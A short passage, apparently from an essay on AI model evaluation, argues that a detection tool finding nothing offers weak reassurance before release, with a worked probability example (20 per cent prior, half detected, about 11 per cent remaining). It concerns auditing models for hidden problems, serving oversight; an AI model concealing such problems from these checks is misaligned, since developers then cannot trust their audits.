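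Developers can wait the least, because they have to decide now whether to release a particular model. They should treat a tool's failure to find a problem as weak reassurance until they know how often it misses one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden problem, and uses a tool that detects half of such problems and never gives a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance is still about 11 per cent.
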